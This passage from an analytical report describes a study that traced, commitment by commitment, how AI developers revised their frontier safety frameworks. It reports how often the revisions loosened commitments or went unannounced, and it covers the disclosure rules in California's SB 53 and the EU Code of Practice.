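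## Version-by-version comparison of AI safety frameworks

The four limits that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed were among their best-known promises, but a safety framework contains dozens of smaller ones. In September 2026, Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks one commitment at a time. The results show how often developers loosened their frameworks and how much of that loosening their own announcements disclosed.

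### How Zhu traced the changes

Seven of the twelve developers with a framework had published at least two labeled versions. Zhu traced 12 of their 19 revisions: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver.

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement that a developer would follow a practice, whether the wording was as firm as "must" or as weak as "may". For each revision, Zhu looked for each old commitment's counterpart in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments. This produced 710 entries, with a commitment appearing more than once if it went through several revisions.

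A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" is material, but moving a sentence to another page is not.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn about each material change by reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, its silent revision rate is

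strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision contained 86 material changes, of which 31 were partially announced and 27 were silent. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was therefore 67 percent (58/86), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 31 percent (27/86).

### Most changes loosened the text

Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of the 306 material changes to existing text, or 75 percent. Leaving out any one developer gives a figure between 67 and 78 percent.

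In 2025, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0, from February, covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published in September, requires that the model has actually been used this way and makes the comparison with "historical rates". DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. If a model could double the 2020-2024 pace, DeepMind would have struggled to deny that it had reached the old threshold. It could now argue that nobody had yet used the model for this, that doubling is not substantial, or that historical rates include the faster years since 2024.

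DeepMind dropped the fixed baseline and the word "can" as well as the doubling, so the threshold would have become looser even if the number had stayed. Removing the doubling alone might not count as a material change, because "e.g." marked it as an example and Zhu's rules treat most changes to examples as immaterial.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already noted this change and several others. DeepMind had named three councils that could review safety decisions, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The same study points out that a company can weaken its public text without changing its internal practices. However, outsiders can usually judge only by the text.

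The 75 percent figure includes mixed changes, which ease one part of a commitment and tighten another. Without them, the share is 70 percent. The figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a tightening, developers tightened their frameworks slightly more often than they loosened them. But a third of the additions came from one Meta revision, and adding a duty to publish a report does not fully make up for removing a duty to stop.

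Correcting honest mistakes should tighten commitments as well as loosen them, so a ratio of three weakenings to one strengthening suggests that the changes also had another cause. Companies may have been under pressure, or their first versions may have promised too much, which would leave more room to loosen than to tighten. Zhu similarly notes that no theory predicts equal numbers. However, the frameworks were not very strict by the standards of other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 percent, so companies could apparently have written stricter commitments.

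### What developers told their readers

Developers published some account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 36 percent, partially announced 34 percent, and did not announce 30 percent. The share of unannounced changes was therefore 64 percent if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they don't (the lenient rate). Zhu excluded xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of them. Counting their 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

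The companies announced the best-known relaxations. OpenAI listed its clause about less careful rivals in its changelog. Zhu also coded Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause as announced, because the company had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". That was generous, since the passage does not mention a pause.

Unannounced changes were often narrower. In 2025 OpenAI added a footnote under which a model derived from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The company did not include this among the twelve items in its changelog. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and did not mention this in its long explanation of the new policy.

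Weakenings were harder to learn about than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers were thus about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less likely to disclose the weakening itself.

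Vaughan's account of how knowledge stayed in separate parts of NASA could explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they are vaguer about changes that weaken a framework. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organizations that show outsiders one set of rules but follow another. The cause could also be innocent, since changelog writers may be proudest of what they have added.

Longer explanations did not help readers much. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words but fully announced only a third of the material changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to announce changes more fully, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Only redlines, which mark every edit in the text, showed every change. Anthropic published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for the February 2026 revision, its largest. As a check, Zhu traced one of the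 redlined revisions and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the accompanying prose omitted two or described them only vaguely.

### How reliable the counts are

A Claude model helped with the first pass of coding the changes, Zhu reviewed the disputed or uncertain entries, and other Claude models repeated some of the work. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its framework is in the sample. The results don't obviously favor Anthropic, since its two traced revisions had some of the highest shares of weakenings.

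The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, two models scored about 0.6 on this last question, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The main difficulty was telling announced changes from partially announced ones.

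Zhu's corrections show that the lenient rate depends most on judgment. An earlier round of coding put it at 53 percent, far above the final 30. The same round put the share of weakenings at 77 percent and the strict rate at 67 percent, both close to the final figures. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20. Nobody has made similar counts for other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high.

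### Weakened promises to pause

Counting every commitment equally gives dropping a promise to pause the same weight as holding a staff meeting less often. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment instead. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of these promises now depend on what competitors do.

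Meta's case shows how much such a judgment can depend on interpretation. Under its old framework, staff were not to release a model that posed a high risk, and had to bring the risk down to moderate. Under the new one, from April 2026, they are to "deploy with mitigations" once safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower, and they need strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu codes this change as an announced weakening with a mixed effect. One of the institute's reviewers thought DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, yet in December 2025 METR still listed DeepMind among eight developers with conditions for halting development. DeepMind may have removed those conditions in its next revision, or the reviewer may have read the same text more strictly.

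Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The evidence also predates OpenAI's training pause in August and Anthropic's delay in November.

Zhu's counts give little support to one reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If the claim were right, Anthropic's rivals should have loosened their own frameworks soon afterwards, as the cascade argument predicts. DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its pause. DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Meta strengthened 13 and weakened 11. Two months may have been too short for a response. xAI's revision in June mostly weakened its framework, but xAI had been loosening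 it since 2025.

### A rough test of timing

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, before the other developers, so Zhu's data allow a crude test of whether early commitments last longer, though the study was not designed for this. The table uses the earliest substantial revision that Zhu traced for each developer, leaving out an xAI revision with a single material change. "Weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments, and the last column excludes additions.

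| Developer | Date of older version | Months until next version | Commitments in older version | Weakened | Strengthened | Weakened as share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 13 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 82% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 16 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Naver | June 2024 | 25 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | 8 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 71% |
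| Microsoft | February 2025 | 12 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| xAI | February 2025 | 6 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 14 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 46% |

In the two frameworks from 2023, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, 77 of the 89 changes to existing commitments (87 percent) weakened them. In the other five developers' frameworks, 65 of 103 changes (63 percent) did. The gap is wider when unchanged commitments are included. Anthropic and OpenAI weakened 68 percent of all the commitments in their older versions, while the other five developers weakened 36 percent.

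The earlier frameworks therefore did worse. If the date made no difference, the two oldest of the seven frameworks would take the top two places by chance about one time in 21. But several other differences between the developers could produce the same result.

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their frameworks the most, probably mainly because their first versions made demanding promises. Later developers could see which promises had become awkward and avoid making them. The Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+ for safety frameworks in 2026, the two best grades, so their frameworks had apparently not become the loosest.

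The firms also differ in ways unrelated to the date. Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced a version from May 2025, which was newer than any other firm's earlier version in the table. Even so, 56 of the 60 changes it made to existing commitments (93 percent) weakened them. This suggests that Anthropic's circumstances mattered more than the age of the document, although some of the commitments in the May 2025 version dated from 2023.

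Anthropic and OpenAI waited about 14 months on average before the revisions in the table, and the other five companies waited about 13, so elapsed time seems to explain little of the difference between the two groups. How close each company was to its own thresholds probably matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI were building some of the most capable models, so they had more reason to expect their limits to constrain them soon.

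The sample also has gaps. DeepMind first published a framework in May 2024, but Zhu did not trace its first revision, so the table shows its second. Without DeepMind, the share for later developers is 61 percent instead of 63. Five other developers are missing because they had published only one version. Their limits remain in place, perhaps only because nothing has tested them.

A better test would follow each commitment from the version in which it first appeared. Zhu's appendices don't break the results down by the age of a commitment. They only compare revisions before and after January 2026. Weakenings made up 78 percent of changes to existing text before that date and 72 percent after it. But Zhu has released the coded entries and the text of the frameworks, so another researcher could work out each commitment's age and check whether older commitments were more likely to be weakened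 than newer ones at the same company. Anthropic's framework would be the best place to start because it has many versions.

### Legal duties on revision

Two sets of rules now cover changes to AI safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to the text quoted by METR, they must review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification".

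Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, but the public may get only a summary.

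California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law penalizes developers for violating their frameworks but leaves the frameworks easy to amend, so a developer that expects to break one of its own limits has a reason to change the limit first.

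A company can also lower its own commitments to the legal minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which matches the yearly reviews that California and the EU require. In its changelog, Microsoft described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and did not mention that reviews would be less frequent.

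Anthropic's separate legal compliance document has gone through four versions since December 2025. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research repeatedly and its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at least once. But when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts them, so readers could not check whether the thresholds had become looser.

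Both sets of rules require developers to justify changes to their frameworks. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a developer can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. The strict silent revision rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 percent for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but the rates show no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

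Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy this duty automatically, but it would fall short of the proposal's own standard. Anthropic did not publish the direction of two of the five changes in the redlined revision that Zhu traced. A redline can also make an important edit hard to find among dozens of trivial ones. Readers would need both the marked-up text and a short list of changes.

Such a list would make quiet weakening easier to catch, which should make it riskier for companies to break a promise. It would have done less to stop the largest relaxations, because Anthropic and OpenAI made those openly and nobody outside the companies could block them. To catch the smaller changes, the AI Office could compile the lists without a new rule, since it already receives every version of each signatory's framework.
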